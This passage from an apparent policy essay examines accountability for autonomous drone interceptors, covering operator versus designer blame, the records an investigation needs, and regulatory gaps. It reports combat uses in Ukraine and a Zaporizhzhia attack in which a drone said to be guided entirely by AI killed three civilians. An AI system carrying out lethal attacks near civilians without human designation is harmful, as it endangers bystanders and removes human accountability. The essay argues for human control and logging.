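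The operator can still be at fault. Someone who has 49 seconds, sees a friendly flight listed at the target's position and approves the attack anyway has made a real decision. Moving all the blame to the designers would be as unfair as leaving it all with the operator, and it would give crews less reason to check before approving an attack.

### What an investigation needs

To tell these cases apart, investigators need to reconstruct what each person and each piece of software had in front of them. They would need at least:

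- the sensor data and tracks, including any merged or swapped tracks
- the interceptor's video, with the detector's boxes and confidence scores
- the software version and its settings, including the threshold and what happens if the operator doesn't respond
- a recording of the operator's screen
- the times of the alert, approval, lock and any abort order
- the limits in force and the flight list as it stood at that moment

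The screen recording matters because the sensor data may contain a warning that the operator never saw. If the radar had recorded a transponder signal from the light aircraft but the software had left it off the map, the sensor data alone would make the operator look careless.

The clocks must also agree. At a closing speed of 100 m/s, a half-second clock error shifts the interceptor's reconstructed position by 50 metres. In the earlier example, an abort order had to arrive while the interceptor was at least 40 metres from the target, so that error could make a timely order look late, or the reverse.

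A cheap memory card could hold the records of hundreds of one-minute flights. If the software saves 200 bytes of results for each of 25 pictures a second and compresses the video to 5 megabits a second, each flight would produce 0.3 megabytes of results and about 38 megabytes of video. Preserving the records is harder, because a rammer may destroy them in the collision. It could send them to the ground as it flies, but if the link fails, the last seconds will be missing. A protected card on board would help if somebody finds the wreck.

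No published American rule appears to require this set of records for an interceptor. Directive 3000.09 applies the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for auditable methods, data and documentation. Those cover how engineers built the system but don't specify what a crew must keep after an attack. Other military rules require units to report and investigate possible violations of the law of war, but investigators can only examine data that the system saved. The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but exempts systems used only for military purposes.

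Scher's announcement of the Bumblebee V2 purchase describes the collision and the recognition software but does not mention logs. The $500 million contract that the Department of War announced in May could still require them, since announcements rarely list every technical term. Ukraine already records hits on video to verify kills. Also keeping the video when an interceptor misses or hits the wrong object would be a small additional step, and that video would be much more useful to an investigator than video of successful hits.

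### Does it matter that the target is a machine?

The best argument for autonomy in these weapons is that their intended targets have no one on board, while a slow interception may let a warhead reach a barracks full of people. Sparrow himself gave more attention to the ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings in *Robots and respect* (2016). An interceptor that attacks fast drones over closed, empty ground is about as strong a candidate for such targeting as any weapon could be.

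But people can still be in danger, as the light aircraft and the house in the invented cases show. So autonomy is easier to accept over an empty training range than over a suburb, even against the same drone.

Another worry is that an armed force could turn the same technology against people. An earlier version of the Bumblebee has been used in combat in Ukraine. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team in some abandoned warehouses, and jamming had defeated two ordinary attack drones. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, picked out one building on the Bumblebee's camera. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone dived by itself. It lost its radio link on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It is unclear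 whether anyone was hurt.

This attack was aimed at people. Lipa and Bober chose the building, and the drone finished an attack they had already started, so the case doesn't show software choosing people to kill. The explosive Bumblebee was in combat in Ukraine by early 2025, before the US Army bought the ramming V2. The technology in this case therefore moved from attacking people and vehicles to hitting drones, and the attack doesn't show anyone converting an interceptor into an attack drone.

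The technology could return to targeting people fairly easily, because the maker already advertises software that marks soldiers as well as drones. According to DroneXL, the company's engineers told Ukrainians that a person must designate the target. That rule is the main barrier between marking a soldier on a screen and attacking one automatically. Another company, X-Drone, has developed quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a person's involvement. Its pilots can abort an attack while the link works, but if the link fails, the drones could seek targets on their own. DroneXL reports that it isn't clear whether this has happened.

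Leaving out the explosive is a limited safeguard, because an interceptor could still kill someone on the ground if its software could steer it into them. An Anvil flying at 45 m/s carries about 5.4 kilojoules of kinetic energy, more than fifty times the amount that cautious planners treat as fatal to a person.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, attributes the deaths to a drone guided entirely by an experimental AI system. The drone was not an interceptor and may have shared no code with one, but the case shows the danger of letting software carry out an entire attack on a ground target near civilians.

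An armed force that approves an automatic interceptor because its targets are machines should write that reason into the approval. The maker could program the software not to attack anything on or near the ground, and could leave people out of the objects it recognises. Any update that removed either limit should need a new approval from an official who would be answerable for attacks on people.
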